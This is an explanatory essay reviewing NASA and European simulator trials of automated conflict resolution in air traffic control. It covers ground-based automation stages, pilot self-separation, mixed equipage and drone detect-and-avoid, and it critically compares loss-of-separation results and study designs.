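Between 2007 and 2012, NASA's Ames Research Center in California tested roughly the system that AERA's planners had imagined, in which a computer on the ground finds conflicts, solves most of them and sends the clearances itself. In the last of these trials, controllers who supervised the computer had no more losses of separation at twice normal traffic than they had at normal traffic without it, and they found the work easier. Losses were most common at an intermediate stage, where the computer only advised, but the trial's design does not allow the conclusion that partial automation is the worst kind.

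### Two layers and a data link

The system is based on the Advanced Airspace Concept, which Heinz Erzberger of NASA Ames published in 2001. It divides conflicts by the time remaining before the predicted loss of separation, as Prevot, Mercer and colleagues explain in *Evaluation of High Density Air Traffic Operations with Automation for Separation Assurance*.

If more than three minutes remain, a program called the Autoresolver looks for a complete new route that avoids the other traffic and then returns the aircraft to its original path. Homola (2008), in *Analysis of human and automated separation assurance at varying traffic levels*, describes how it does this:

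1. It identifies the type of conflict, such as a climbing aircraft meeting a level one, and lists possible manoeuvres in order of preference. It usually moves an aircraft that is passing through rather than one arriving at or leaving a nearby airport.
2. It draws up a simple path for the first manoeuvre on the list.
3. It turns this into a full flight path, allowing for the weather and the aircraft's performance, and rejects the path if the aircraft could not fly it.
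4. It checks the path against the other traffic. If a conflict remains, or the path creates a new one, it tries the next manoeuvre.

With less than three minutes left, this process is too slow, because the crew needs time to receive, review, load and start flying the new route. A second program, TSAFE (Tactical Separation Assured Flight Environment), calculates an emergency turn for one or both aircraft. The turn keeps them apart for a few minutes, after which the controller or the Autoresolver must find a route back. TSAFE is also the safety net for conflicts that the Autoresolver has missed or failed to solve.

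The Autoresolver's routes reach the aircraft by data link, and the crew can load them straight into the flight management system, the onboard computer that guides the aircraft along its planned path. Instructions for emergency turns go over a separate high-priority data link. If the Autoresolver can't find a solution, or its solution would delay or divert a flight too much, the ground computer alerts the controller.

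In the earlier example, the computer might detect eight minutes ahead that the eastbound airliner's climb would cause a conflict, and send the crew a route that passes behind the northbound flight. If the eastbound crew started climbing without warning and only two minutes remained, TSAFE would order a turn. The two layers work independently, but both need accurate information about where the aircraft are going, so an unexpected movement can cause problems for both.

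### Three ways to resolve the same conflicts

The first trial, in 2007, tested the Autoresolver with people whose only task was to resolve conflicts. Homola recruited four retired controllers and five pilots and students. They worked two combined sectors with about 30, 60 or 90 aircraft, or one, two and three times normal traffic. The software highlighted every conflict, and Homola told the participants to trust it completely.

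In the manual mode, participants worked out solutions with a planning tool that showed whether a proposed path was clear. In the interactive mode, they could also ask the Autoresolver for a solution and then accept, change or reject it. In the automatic mode, the Autoresolver worked without people.

| Average losses of separation per run | Manual | Interactive | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
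| Twice normal | 1.81 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| Three times normal | 28.19 | 4.13 | 3.5 |

At three times normal traffic, participants in the manual mode had almost one loss of separation per minute. One retired controller gave up during both of these runs, so the averages cover the other eight participants. Access to the Autoresolver reduced losses by about 85 percent at this traffic level and significantly reduced workload across the whole trial.

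The comparison with the automatic mode is weaker, because Homola ran that mode only once on each of two scenarios per traffic level. The Autoresolver also waited until a conflict was eight minutes away, while people could start at 12. The figures of 0.56 and 1.0 therefore don't show that a person and a computer together are safer than a computer alone. But the difference between manual and interactive work is large, and it comes from the same people handling the same traffic.

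### Aircraft the computer cannot reach

The Autoresolver can send routes only to aircraft with a suitable data link, and airlines would not all install one at the same time. In *Feasibility of Mixed Equipage Operations in the Same Airspace*, Kopardekar, Smith and colleagues tested whether a controller could handle aircraft without data link while the computer managed equipped aircraft in the same sector.

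Four controllers and supervisors from Los Angeles and Denver each worked a single sector in 45-minute runs. The number of unequipped aircraft rose from about 5 to 20 during each run, and the researchers added 0, 15, 30 or 45 equipped ones. The computer resolved conflicts between equipped aircraft by itself. The controller had to resolve any conflict involving an unequipped aircraft, and was asked to move that aircraft where possible. If the workload became too high, unequipped flights could be refused entry.

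The controllers accepted every flight when there were no equipped aircraft, but with 45 they turned away an average of almost 10 flights per run in the more complex of the two sectors. Although the computer handled the extra aircraft, they still took up space and came into conflict with the unequipped ones. In that sector, these mixed conflicts rose from an average of 14 per run with 15 equipped aircraft to 45 per run with 45.

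Voice instructions were part of the problem because, to send an unequipped aircraft around another, the controller had to give it a heading, watch it, and remember to turn it back at the right moment. If they were responsible for separating the aircraft, participants thought they could safely monitor at most three that were climbing, descending or off their planned routes.

Kopardekar and colleagues concluded that the two groups could share airspace "to a limit", which would fall as traffic grew more complex. A study with four participants can't establish where that limit is, but the reason for it is convincing. The study also found that the new ground software added little capacity when every aircraft still relied on voice.

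### Arrival schedules, storms and long afternoons

The Ames team ran a trial that included planted failures in 2008. In early 2010 it gave controllers a fuller version of the job, in which they supervised both layers of the automation and, in some runs, also had to deliver arrivals on schedule.

Homola, Prevot and colleagues (2010) report the half-hour runs at NASA Ames in *A Controller-in-the-Loop Simulation of Ground-Based Automated Separation Assurance*. In *Comparison of Ground-Based and Airborne Function Allocation Concepts for NextGen*, Wing, Prevot and colleagues compare them with trials at NASA Langley in which pilots kept their own aircraft apart. In the Ames runs, 2 losses of separation occurred at about one and a half times normal traffic and 18 at about twice normal. More than 99 percent of conflicts ended without a serious loss, but such a percentage is weak evidence of safety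 when there are hundreds of conflicts.

As traffic grew in the runs without arrival schedules, TSAFE's emergency turns also rose from 12 to 22 percent of all the solutions sent. More than half of the emergency turns in the half-hour runs came from one small sector full of arriving and departing aircraft, although two of the other three sectors held more traffic. One participant said the controller and the automation sometimes seemed to have "fought against each other" to resolve a conflict.

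The longer runs took place on four afternoons and lasted three hours each. Twelve controllers took turns at eight sectors, working one-hour shifts with half-hour breaks. Each afternoon included either 2,216 or 3,060 aircraft, arrival schedules, and storms that grew or faded. In *Automated Air Traffic Control Operations with Weather and Time-Constraints*, Prevot (2011) reported knowing of no earlier attempt to study such automation as the routine way of running a control room.

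Traffic in one sector peaked at 62 aircraft, compared with a present-day limit of 18. Workload depended more on storms and arrival schedules than on the number of aircraft. Controllers called the work "dull and boring" and said they never had to step in when there were no storms or heavy arrivals, but they described it as intense when they had both.

The researchers had scripted 1,450 losses of separation that would happen if nobody intervened, and 42 occurred in 12 hours over eight sectors. In 34 of them, the aircraft came within 4.5 nautical miles of each other. Homola reports that the FAA recorded 681 of the more serious controller errors in the entire United States in 2005. The categories differ and the researchers had deliberately made the simulation difficult, but no authority could accept that rate of losses.

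Prevot and colleagues reviewed recordings of every loss and allowed each to have more than one cause:

| Cause | Share of the 42 losses |
|---|---|
| The computer detected the conflict at the last minute or not at all | 64% |
| An earlier emergency turn led to a new conflict | 24% |
| The planned route did not work well enough | 19% |
| The controller made an error | 12% |
| The controller's solution clashed with the computer's | 12% |
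| A simulation pilot made a mistake | 5% |

At least one aircraft was climbing or descending in 33 of the 42 losses of separation. The paths of these aircraft are the hardest for software to predict, and when it detects a conflict late, a supervisor has almost no time to help. Most of the losses therefore point to a weakness in the automation rather than in its supervisors.

Results also worsened as the runs went on. Controllers had 10 losses of separation in the first hour, 12 in the second and 20 in the third, although average traffic was about the same in the last two hours. Acceptance fell slightly, from 7.15 out of 10 after the first hour to 6.56 after the third. Prevot and colleagues noted that using a tool for a few minutes is different from using it for hours, which is a reason for caution about shorter trials, including the one that followed.

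The researchers asked controllers 13 times which tasks they wanted automated, and 12 times the controllers chose returning aircraft to their routes after an emergency turn. The researchers also asked 33 times which tasks controllers would rather do themselves. The controllers named tasks 17 times, and 13 of those answers included approving climbs and descents. The team began automating the return to route and added a menu showing which altitudes were free of conflicts.

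### The four stages of the 2012 trial

In August 2012, the team took controllers through four stages, from something close to present-day work to supervising the computer. Mercer and colleagues report that each stage had more automation and more traffic than the one before. The reference traffic levels below come from a figure the FAA uses to flag when a sector may be getting too full.

| | Baseline | Minimum | Moderate | Maximum |
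|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference level, aircraft per sector | 18 | 22 | 27 | 36 |
| Aircraft with data link | None | 25% | 50% | All |
| Routine conflicts | Controller solves them | Controller solves them with a planning tool | Controller can ask the Autoresolver | Autoresolver solves them within limits |
| Emergency turns | No help | No help | TSAFE suggests them | TSAFE sends them |
| Responsible for separation | Controller | Controller | Controller | Controller and automation jointly |
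| Losses of separation | 2 | 6 | 15 | 2 |

In the Baseline stage, controllers spoke every clearance and had a list of predicted conflicts much like URET's. In the Minimum stage, software handled handovers and frequency changes for equipped aircraft, but controllers still gave all route and altitude changes by voice. In the Moderate stage, they could send these changes to equipped aircraft by data link.

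In the Maximum stage, the computer could send a solution on its own if it stayed within the limits on delay, turn, altitude and speed given earlier. *Transitioning Resolution Responsibility between the Controller and Automation Team* (Cabrall, Gomez and colleagues, 2013) gives the limit on speed changes as 200 knots, not 50. The computer waited until a conflict was no more than eight minutes away, which gave the controller time to look at it first. If two minutes remained before the conflict, TSAFE sent an emergency turn unless the controller had blocked it.

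A coloured box beside each conflict showed what the computer was doing. White meant it was looking for a solution, green meant it had found one, and light blue meant it had sent the solution. Yellow meant the controller had to deal with the conflict. The supervisor could therefore see some of what controllers in the free-flight experiments had to guess.

The software detected 2,323 conflicts over the four stages, and 25 became losses of separation. Fifteen of these losses happened in the Moderate stage. The Maximum stage had about as many detected conflicts as the Moderate stage but only two losses, the same number as the Baseline stage, which had half the traffic.

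Controllers rated their workload at just under 2 out of 6 in the Maximum stage, compared with nearly 3 in the others, and never above 3. They also gave this stage the highest scores for acceptance and for situation awareness on the SART scale, though spare attention alone can raise a SART score. Ratings for the Moderate stage were much worse, and controllers described the operation as unsafe in 40 percent of their acceptance ratings for it.

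Cabrall and colleagues attribute both losses in the Maximum stage to the simulation. In one, a simulation pilot ignored a clearance to stay at a certain altitude. In the other, a badly designed scenario placed two departing aircraft too close together before they entered the test area. Excluding the second loss seems fair. The case for excluding the first is less clear, because real crews also sometimes fail to follow clearances, and a system with twice the traffic has to cope when they do.

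### How much did the controllers leave to the computer?

Controllers were still actively involved in the Maximum stage. Cabrall and colleagues counted 558 data-link instructions that dealt with conflicts during the six runs. The computer sent 288 of them on its own, and controllers had some part in the other 270, or 48 percent. Controllers also sent 151 instructions to aircraft that were not in conflict at the time. The good results therefore came from a computer with active supervisors, and might not hold if controllers stopped intervening after watching it work well for years.

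The controllers differed widely in how they used the automation. The sector 49 controller mostly let it run and never rated the workload above 2. The sector 38 controller often acted before the computer did and blocked it more than any other controller. This controller did not always trust the computer's solutions and said they "never like the TSAFE resolutions".

Several controllers shared this dislike because TSAFE could only turn aircraft. When a climbing aircraft was heading for a conflict, they thought it was easier and more efficient to stop the climb. In the earlier example, they would hold the eastbound flight at 34,000 feet. A controller who blocked TSAFE in this situation might have had a better plan, so blocking doesn't necessarily indicate too little trust.

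Personal attitude may not explain all the differences between controllers. Sector 38 was narrow, and many of its aircraft were climbing or descending. Aircraft spent more time in sector 49, and most flew level. Because each sector had its own controller, the trial can't separate the effect of the person from that of the airspace.

### Is halfway automation the worst kind?

The Moderate stage had the most losses and the lowest acceptance, and both improved when the computer took over. A plausible explanation is that controllers in the Moderate stage had to judge the computer's advice as well as the traffic, and still do everything else themselves. Mercer and colleagues also suspect that controllers' own solutions created additional conflicts in this stage, but call for further analysis.

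Chance alone is unlikely to explain why the 17 losses in the Moderate and Maximum stages split 15 to 2. If each loss had been independent and equally likely to fall in either stage, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 400 times. But the losses were probably not independent, since only five people worked the radar positions and one bad situation can lead to another.

A more serious problem is that traffic and automation rose together. The Moderate stage had 50 percent more traffic than the Baseline, which more than doubled the number of pairs of aircraft that might conflict, and the controller was still responsible for all of them. The extra losses might have come entirely from the traffic. To find out, the researchers would have needed to run the Baseline tools with 27 aircraft or the Moderate tools with 18.

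The 2007 trial did compare different tools at the same traffic level. At twice normal traffic, participants in the halfway mode, who could ask the Autoresolver for help, had less than a third as many losses of separation as those working manually. This is the best evidence against a general rule that halfway automation is worst. It doesn't prove that the Moderate tools were harmless, because the 2007 participants had perfect conflict detection, data link to every aircraft and no other duties.

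In the Moderate stage, only half the aircraft had data link, so controllers had to use two methods of communication and remember which aircraft needed which. Kopardekar and colleagues had already shown that mixing equipped and unequipped aircraft adds work, even when the computer handles the equipped ones by itself.

The researchers always ran the stages in the same order, from least to most automated, because participants in rehearsals had struggled to keep track of the differences between stages. By the Maximum stage, controllers had practised with most of the tools and knew the airspace well, which probably helped. But practice can't explain why losses rose from the Baseline to the Moderate stage, because it should have reduced them.

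The change in responsibility also makes the ratings harder to compare. Controllers in the Maximum stage were not accountable for conflicts the computer missed, so they no longer had to search for them. This would lower their workload whether or not the computer was reliable. They might also have accepted the system less readily if an inquiry could blame them for its mistakes.

The trial does support the narrower conclusion that advice may not be enough once traffic exceeds what a person can manage, if that person must still make and check every decision. Mercer and colleagues suggested testing a different halfway stage, in which the computer would be responsible for equipped aircraft and the controller for the rest. Kopardekar and colleagues had tried something similar, with reasonable results as long as there weren't too many aircraft of either kind. A fair test would compare the two halfway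 stages at the same traffic level and in varied order.

### After 2013

Mercer and colleagues planned to study why the Moderate stage went wrong and how efficiently aircraft flew in each stage. Eight aircraft in the 2012 trial had kept themselves apart without affecting the ground system's performance, so there was also more to learn about sharing the task with pilots. The automatic system did not go into service, and controllers still made the decisions in 2026.

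The traffic growth that had justified the research also did not happen when expected. When Prevot and colleagues wrote up the 2010 trials, the FAA expected its en-route centres to handle 25 percent more aircraft by 2020, but the pandemic sharply reduced air traffic that year. Kopardekar went on to lead NASA's research on managing small-drone traffic. Small drones mostly fly at low altitudes where controllers do not separate aircraft, so automation can be introduced there without first taking decisions away from a controller.

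## Can pilots keep themselves apart, and who decides when they share the sky with controlled traffic?

In the ground-based trials, one computer kept all the flights in the airspace apart. NASA also studied the opposite approach, airborne self-separation, in which each crew solves its own conflicts with software in the cockpit. Airline pilots mostly managed this in simulators. When they shared the sky with controlled traffic, they chose their own manoeuvres but were responsible for staying clear of the controlled flights. This reduced controllers' work, but controllers worried about the last few minutes before a predicted loss of separation, when they could see that a crew had not yet solved a conflict but could not tell whether it would.

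### How crews keep themselves apart

Each aircraft broadcasts its position, altitude and speed through a system called ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast), about once a second in NASA's simulations. Software in other cockpits uses the broadcasts to predict flight paths and warn of conflicts. It works better if aircraft also broadcast their intent, meaning the points where they plan to turn, climb or descend. Without intent, the software can only project an aircraft's present movement, so a planned turn can cause a conflict with little warning.

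In simulations at NASA's Langley Research Center in 2010, Wing and colleagues gave pilots four rules, in order of priority:

1. Resolve a conflict without delay when the software gives an alert.
2. Check any change of path with the software before making it.
3. Meet any constraint set by air traffic control, such as an arrival time.
4. Let the flight management system fly the aircraft as much as possible, because that makes its path more predictable.

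In the earlier example, the eastbound crew would enter the climb to 37,000 feet, see that it conflicted with the northbound flight, and choose another altitude or wait. They would not need a controller's approval.

If a conflict arises anyway, both crews might dodge in the same direction. Right-of-way rules can prevent this. In visual flying, a pilot gives way to an aircraft converging from the right, so the eastbound crew would give way to the northbound one. Langley's software applied similar rules automatically. It first alerted the crew that had to give way, then alerted the other crew if the conflict remained. The Dutch laboratory NLR let both aircraft manoeuvre and calculated the manoeuvres so that each would widen the gap. Both methods are forms of implicit coordination, because the crews don't have to talk to each other.

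The pilots' responsibility was narrower than the term "self-separation" suggests. They relied on software to find conflicts, had no duty to look for them themselves, and were not liable for any that the software missed or found too late. The same was true of the controllers in NASA's matching ground-based experiment.

The pilots at Langley did choose the solution, and some evidence suggests that choosing helps pilots follow the traffic. Dao, Brandt and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of Automation Assisted Aircraft Separation on Situation Awareness*, had airline pilots resolve conflicts in three-minute scenarios and then answer questions with the display still in view. The 12 pilots in the analysis took an average of 27 seconds to answer when they had simply carried out the computer's solution, 20 seconds when they could change it, and 18 seconds when they had devised their own. Their accuracy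 was about the same in all three cases. All the pilots did the automated trials first, so practice could explain some of the difference, although they showed no sign of getting faster during those trials.

### Delegating a single task

A controller can also hand over much less than the whole job. Researchers call it limited delegation when the controller asks one crew to stay clear of one other aircraft, as in the earlier example. The controller can delegate even less by asking the crew only to hold a set gap behind the aircraft in front.

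| | Spacing | Limited delegation | Full self-separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the crew does | Holds a gap behind one aircraft | Stays clear of one aircraft | Stays clear of all traffic |
| Who is responsible for separation | Controller | Crew, for that pair only | Crew |
| When it ends | When the controller says so | When the aircraft have passed each other | When the flight returns to ground control |

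In limited delegation, the controller still decides whether the crew should take over separation. This avoids much of the uncertainty about who is in charge, but it saves the controller less work because they still have to spot the conflict, choose the pair of aircraft and explain the task.

Bilimoria (2012) surveyed 12 years of separation studies and classified them by how they divided the job between air and ground and by how they divided it between people and automation. These are separate choices. For example, a cockpit computer could steer the aircraft around a conflict without the crew's approval, and a controller on the ground could resolve every conflict manually.

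### From free flight to iFly

The idea became prominent in 1995, when a task force of the American aviation standards body RTCA published a plan for free flight. Airlines wanted to choose their own routes and altitudes, and satellite navigation and data link seemed to make that possible.

In the late 1990s, NLR used a simulator to test whether pilots could keep themselves apart. The pilots found the workload acceptable even in traffic three times as dense as the Western European average. This was more encouraging than NLR's results with controllers.

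The Mediterranean Free Flight project followed in the early 2000s. Southern European air traffic services and their partners studied self-separation over the sea, where there was less traffic, and concluded that it was feasible in low to medium traffic.

The European iFly project then studied busier airspace. Its concept made every en-route aircraft responsible for its own separation without any support from air traffic control, although flights still had to meet traffic flow constraints (iFly, 2010). The team planned to find out where this fell short and add ground support only there. NLR researchers later estimated the collision risk in computer simulations and found that the concept could remain safe in much denser traffic than Europe had at the time. The simulations used mathematical models of pilots instead of real pilots, so they are better evidence about the system's logic than about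 how crews would behave.

### The same traffic, separated from the air and from the ground

NASA's half-hour ground-based runs at Ames in March 2010 had a counterpart at Langley, where pilots separated their own aircraft. Both experiments used the same airspace above 29,000 feet around Kansas City and Indianapolis, and started with the same aircraft in the same places. They also used the same two traffic levels and, in some runs, the same arrival times.

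| | Ground-based, at Ames | Airborne, at Langley |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 controllers | 48 pilots, 46 of them in the analysis |
| Losses of separation in the shared data | 0 | 6 |
| Average extra distance flown, 1.5 times normal traffic | About 2 nautical miles | 0.8 nautical miles |
| Average extra distance flown, twice normal traffic | 5 to 6 nautical miles | 3 to 4 nautical miles |
| Deviation from scheduled arrival time, 95% of flights | 21 seconds or less | 9 seconds or less |
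| What significantly raised workload in the half-hour runs | More traffic | Arrival times |

Wing and colleagues warn against comparing the two systems' losses of separation, which seem to favour the ground computer. The shared data included only the 12 aircraft per run that pilots flew at Langley, and only while those aircraft were in the four sectors that controllers staffed at Ames. None of the ground-based system's 20 losses in the half-hour runs involved those 12 aircraft. Langley also ran each scenario with four groups of pilots, while Ames had two groups of controllers.

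Faults in the simulation caused many of the airborne losses. Pilots flew a small share of the several hundred aircraft at Langley, and software flew the rest. The pilots had ten losses, including four outside the shared sectors, and all ten involved an aircraft flown by software. Some of those aircraft broadcast the wrong target altitude, so the pilots got no more than 20 seconds' warning. Others never detected the pilot's aircraft, so they didn't try to avoid it. Wing and colleagues attributed five losses to automation or simulation faults alone, four to a mixture of such faults and pilot error, and one to a pilot who became overloaded and broke the rules by descending into a conflict.

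At least some of the nine losses could also happen outside the laboratory, though. A real aircraft can broadcast bad data, and a crew that relies on the broadcasts might not notice until too late.

Controllers reported more mental demand and time pressure as traffic increased, but extra traffic alone did not significantly affect pilots' workload ratings. Supporters of self-separation would predict this difference, because each pilot still had only one aircraft to look after. Pilots rated their workload at an acceptable 3 or below on a ten-point scale after 85 percent of the half-hour runs. They also said that safety had been compromised in 11 percent of the runs, most of them at the higher traffic level.

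The pilots' shorter routes are harder to interpret, partly because the pilots could use altitudes between the standard 1,000-foot levels, while flights managed from the ground could not. Each pilot also worked alone, without the second crew member who would normally check a manoeuvre, and nobody had to deal with equipment failures or inaccurate wind forecasts.

Even with perfect simulators, the experiments could not have shown whether separation works better from the air or from the ground. The ground computer solved most conflicts without a person, but a pilot took part in every solution at Langley. The two systems differed in both of the ways Bilimoria distinguished, and either could have caused a difference in results. NASA wanted to learn how to compare the two systems and eventually combine them, not to choose between them.

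### Sharing the sky

Self-separating aircraft would at first have to fly among controlled ones. NASA tried this in 2004 with 22 airline pilots and 5 controllers. Lee, Prevot and colleagues describe the trial in *Impact of Free Maneuvering Aircraft on Ground-Side Operations in Mixed Airspace*. Controllers kept controlled flights apart from each other, and self-separating crews were responsible for every conflict that involved their own aircraft.

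The controllers' screens showed self-separating aircraft only faintly, with few details. They showed a conflict between a self-separating flight and a controlled one only if the crew had not solved it three minutes before the predicted loss of separation. Crews were supposed to solve these conflicts at least two minutes before the predicted loss. Between the three-minute and two-minute points, the controller could call the crew but did not have to.

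| | All controlled | Mixed, similar traffic | Mixed, more traffic | Mixed, most traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most aircraft at once in the Amarillo sector | 26 | 26 | 35 | 44 |
| Late conflicts shown to controllers | None possible | 28 | 54 | 88 |
| Losses of separation | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

Controllers' workload depended mainly on how many aircraft they controlled, and adding self-separating aircraft barely changed it. Workload was lower in all the mixed conditions than when they controlled every aircraft.

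Yet the controllers ranked the all-controlled condition as the safest and the busiest mixed condition as the least safe. A rise in late conflicts helps explain this ranking. Most of the increase came from aircraft flown by software or by staff who each handled several flights. Late conflicts involving the airline pilots hardly changed, at 15, 19 and 17. The increase therefore reflects the simulation more than the performance of real crews, but controllers still had to watch those conflicts develop.

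Controllers often couldn't tell whether a crew was already acting or whether its plan would work. Self-separating aircraft also took up the space controllers needed to turn or descend their own flights. Lee and colleagues recognised that controllers who see little of the self-separating traffic are unprepared to help in an emergency, but that following it closely enough to help removes the saving in workload that justified the idea.

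A clearer rule about those last minutes would reduce the confusion. Lee and colleagues suggested either making the cockpit and ground systems compatible enough to share the task, or leaving it entirely to the crew and reconsidering whether to alert the controller. The second option is logically consistent, but controllers might not be told when two aircraft were converging. They had already said they should be able to watch for conflicts that might endanger passengers, even conflicts they were not responsible for.

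### The eight aircraft of 2012

NASA returned to mixed traffic in 2012 with two more experiments. In the Ames trial, airline pilots flew eight self-separating aircraft through the five Cleveland sectors in all four stages of automation. Mercer and colleagues report that these aircraft had no impact on the ground system's performance. Johnson, Lewis and colleagues (2013) are slightly more cautious, writing in *Pilot and Controller Evaluations of Separation Function Allocation in Air Traffic Management* that the aircraft had "little impact" on controllers' ability to separate the other flights.

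At the reference level of 36 aircraft per sector, the five sectors would hold 180 aircraft, so the eight self-separating flights would make up less than 5 percent of the traffic. The trial shows that controllers could tolerate a few such aircraft, but not what would happen if they made up most of the traffic, as they did in the busiest condition in 2004.

The other experiment, at Langley, tested how late a crew could receive a warning and still avoid a controlled aircraft. In *Pilot Subjective Assessments During an Investigation of Separation Function Allocation*, Burke, Wing and Lewis report that 17 two-pilot crews each faced 12 scripted conflicts and always had to give way. The crews prevented a loss of separation in every conflict that the software detected more than one minute ahead, but they would have preferred at least five minutes' notice. Their workload was generally low to medium,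 and highest when they lost separation.

The one-minute result is encouraging, but the conflicts were prepared, the tool was working, and the crew knew what the experiment was about. Although the result is a reasonable estimate of what pilots can do, it is a poor basis for deciding how much warning to give them on an ordinary flight.

### Would self-separation increase capacity?

The main argument for self-separation is that every new aircraft brings its own crew and computer. When traffic in a sector doubles from 18 to 36 aircraft, the number of pairs a controller has to consider roughly quadruples, but the number of other aircraft each crew has to consider only about doubles, from 17 to 35.

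The task of keeping aircraft apart still grows with traffic. In the 2004 trial, each self-separating aircraft had to solve nearly twice as many conflicts in the most crowded mixed condition as in the least crowded, although simple changes of route or altitude resolved most of them. With self-separation, the controller's workload no longer limits capacity, but crews still need room to manoeuvre.

Supporters also point out that self-separation has no central computer whose failure would affect every flight. *For Spacious Skies*, which argues for self-separation in American airspace, adds that crews would have more flexibility and fewer restrictions. The argument about failure is only partly convincing. One broken cockpit system would affect one aircraft, but a fault in widely used software could affect hundreds, as the wrong altitudes at Langley showed on a small scale. The ADS-B broadcasts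 also rely on satellite navigation, which jamming can disrupt across a region.

Cost is a bigger obstacle. Since 2020, American rules have required most aircraft in busy airspace to broadcast their position, but self-separation also needs a receiver, conflict software, new displays and trained crews. The rules do not require aircraft to broadcast their intended flight paths. In the 2012 experiments, self-separating aircraft had fewer alerts and deviations when they had this information about the controlled flights, so the benefit to one airline depends partly on equipment that others have not had to buy.

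The rule that self-separating aircraft must give way makes this worse. It protects controllers from extra work and is probably the only rule they would accept at first, but it means that the first airlines to pay for the equipment would have to manoeuvre around everyone else. Johnson and colleagues found that self-separating flights took less efficient paths through dense traffic when controllers were working by hand and aircraft shared less information, conditions that the first users would also face.

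### Detect and avoid

Controllers still separate airliners in en-route airspace in 2026, and the most active work on self-separation now concerns uncrewed aircraft. Their pilots are on the ground and can't see nearby traffic from a cockpit, so they need a detect-and-avoid system. It first gives the remote pilot guidance on remaining well clear of other traffic and, if that fails, issues an instruction to manoeuvre to avoid a collision.

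*RPAS accommodated operations non-segregated in airspace classes D to G*, a workshop presentation led by D'Silva (2026), reports on European tests of such systems for inspection and surveillance flights. These flights would mostly be in lower airspace, where controllers do not separate flights on instrument rules from those flying visually. The remote pilot is therefore responsible for staying clear of visual traffic and does not take over this duty from a controller.

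The teams simulated millions of encounters to compare the risk of collision with and without the systems. Both systems reduced the risk enough to meet the target when two uncrewed aircraft met, but generally not when an uncrewed aircraft met other traffic. In some of the Swedish company Saab's simulations, the calculated risk was more than ten times higher with the system than without it. The teams blamed unrealistic encounters, in which too many of the other aircraft turned, climbed or slowed abruptly. They may well be right, but they still have to repeat the simulations with better traffic models to confirm it.

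Tests with people found a different problem. Controllers worked seven simulated runs near Clermont-Ferrand, France, that included one uncrewed aircraft. The system first showed the aircraft's remote pilot a narrow range of headings to avoid. The range then widened quickly, and advice to climb or descend arrived about 15 seconds after the advice to turn. By the end, the display no longer showed the pilot a usable way to stay clear. A pilot who had already agreed a turn with the controller might have to change it while the controller still expected the original turn.

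Controllers there had no difficulty coordinating with the remote pilot. But after a separate Swedish simulation, Saab and the Swedish air traffic service LFV recommended writing procedures for controllers, because only the remote pilots had been given procedures. Flight tests are at an early stage. The American company Honeywell flew an uncrewed aircraft in the Czech Republic in September 2025 and had it avoid simulated traffic. The French company Safran began test flights against a real aircraft on 17 February 2026, with a safety pilot on board.

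## What have European trials found about dividing the work between controller and machine?

In NASA's mixed airspace, either a controller or a crew kept each flight clear of the others. European researchers have tried a similar division inside a sector, with a ground computer in place of the crew. The computer runs some flights from entry to exit and the controller runs the rest. Maastricht controllers who tried this in simulators were willing to work that way under certain conditions, but they had trouble when one of their flights came into conflict with one of the computer's. The experiments did not test whether controllers could take over the computer's flights after a failure.

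Most automation projects instead automate one task after another for every flight, which de Rooij calls a function-based strategy. Giving the machine full control of a limited set of flights is a constraint-based strategy. Carmakers have tried both. Some add cruise control, then steering, to cars that go anywhere, while others run driverless taxis only in certain parts of a city.

### More automation for every flight

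In the 1990s, Eurocontrol and several national research centres developed planning tools for controllers in a programme called PHARE. They tried the tools in three large simulations, called demonstrations. The software predicted each flight's path in space and time, checked it against the others and helped the controller edit it. Suitably equipped aircraft could agree on a path with the ground by data link. Controllers still decided how to resolve conflicts, so PHARE is better evidence about planning tools than about supervising a machine.

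ERASMUS, a European project of the late 2000s, went further by removing conflicts before the controller noticed them. The computer would send aircraft requests to fly up to about 6 percent slower or 3 percent faster than planned, changes small enough not to disturb the controller's picture of the traffic.

Such changes can be enough if they start early. Suppose two airliners at the same altitude, each covering 8 nautical miles a minute, are on tracks that cross at right angles and will reach the crossing point at the same moment. If one flies 6 percent slower for the last 20 minutes, it falls almost 10 miles behind schedule, and the two pass nearly 7 miles apart. Speeding one up by 3 percent would leave a gap of only about 3.4 miles, so the computer would have to start earlier or adjust both aircraft. The method also needs very accurate predictions, because an unexpected wind of 5 knots would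 move an aircraft 1.7 miles in the same 20 minutes.

ERASMUS avoids burdening the controller with advice, but a controller can't supervise changes designed to go unnoticed. A controller who turned one of the aircraft for another reason could unknowingly undo the computer's solution.

When a tool shows its solution, a controller has to check it. De Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024), in *Flight-Based Control Allocation*, argue that checking a solution may take a controller as long as finding one, or longer. They compare the machine to a trainee whose instructor has to watch every move. They call this arrangement serial because the machine and the controller both handle each flight. In a parallel arrangement, they handle different flights.

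Other research supports part of this argument. De Rooij cites a 2022 study by Westin and colleagues in which controllers' acceptance of computer-generated solutions depended more on whether the solutions matched their own way of working than on how well the software explained them. *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues, 2022) cites research finding that controllers who leave conflict detection to a machine but still resolve the conflicts themselves have lower situation awareness and choose less efficient solutions.

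But De Rooij's thesis also cites a 2016 air traffic control study by Martin and colleagues in which full automation gave worse overall results than an intermediate level involving both a person and a machine. In NASA's 2012 trial, the intermediate stage did worst, although it also had different traffic and equipment. Together, these results give little support to any general rule about which level of automation is best.

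Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* describes a validation session at ENAC, the French civil aviation university, for a digital assistant that helps controllers resolve conflicts.

### Adjusting the automation to the controller

If a fixed level of automation leaves controllers overloaded in busy periods and bored in quiet ones, the level could change during the shift. Researchers call automation adaptable when the controller changes the level and adaptive when the system does.

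The SESAR project MINIMA studied adaptive automation as a remedy for controllers' fading vigilance. In an experiment published by Di Flumeri and colleagues in 2019, professional controllers wore EEG sensors and an eye tracker, and every five minutes the system used these measurements to set the level of automation. De Rooij reports that performance and satisfaction improved, but that the system had only two levels, so the level was often too high or too low. In a busy sector, a conflict can also develop and become urgent between two adjustments.

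AUTOPACE, another SESAR project from the same period, dealt with training. Its researchers built a psychological model of how automation might affect controllers' attention and stress, and used it to propose what future controllers should learn. The training has to be tested on controllers to find out whether it works.

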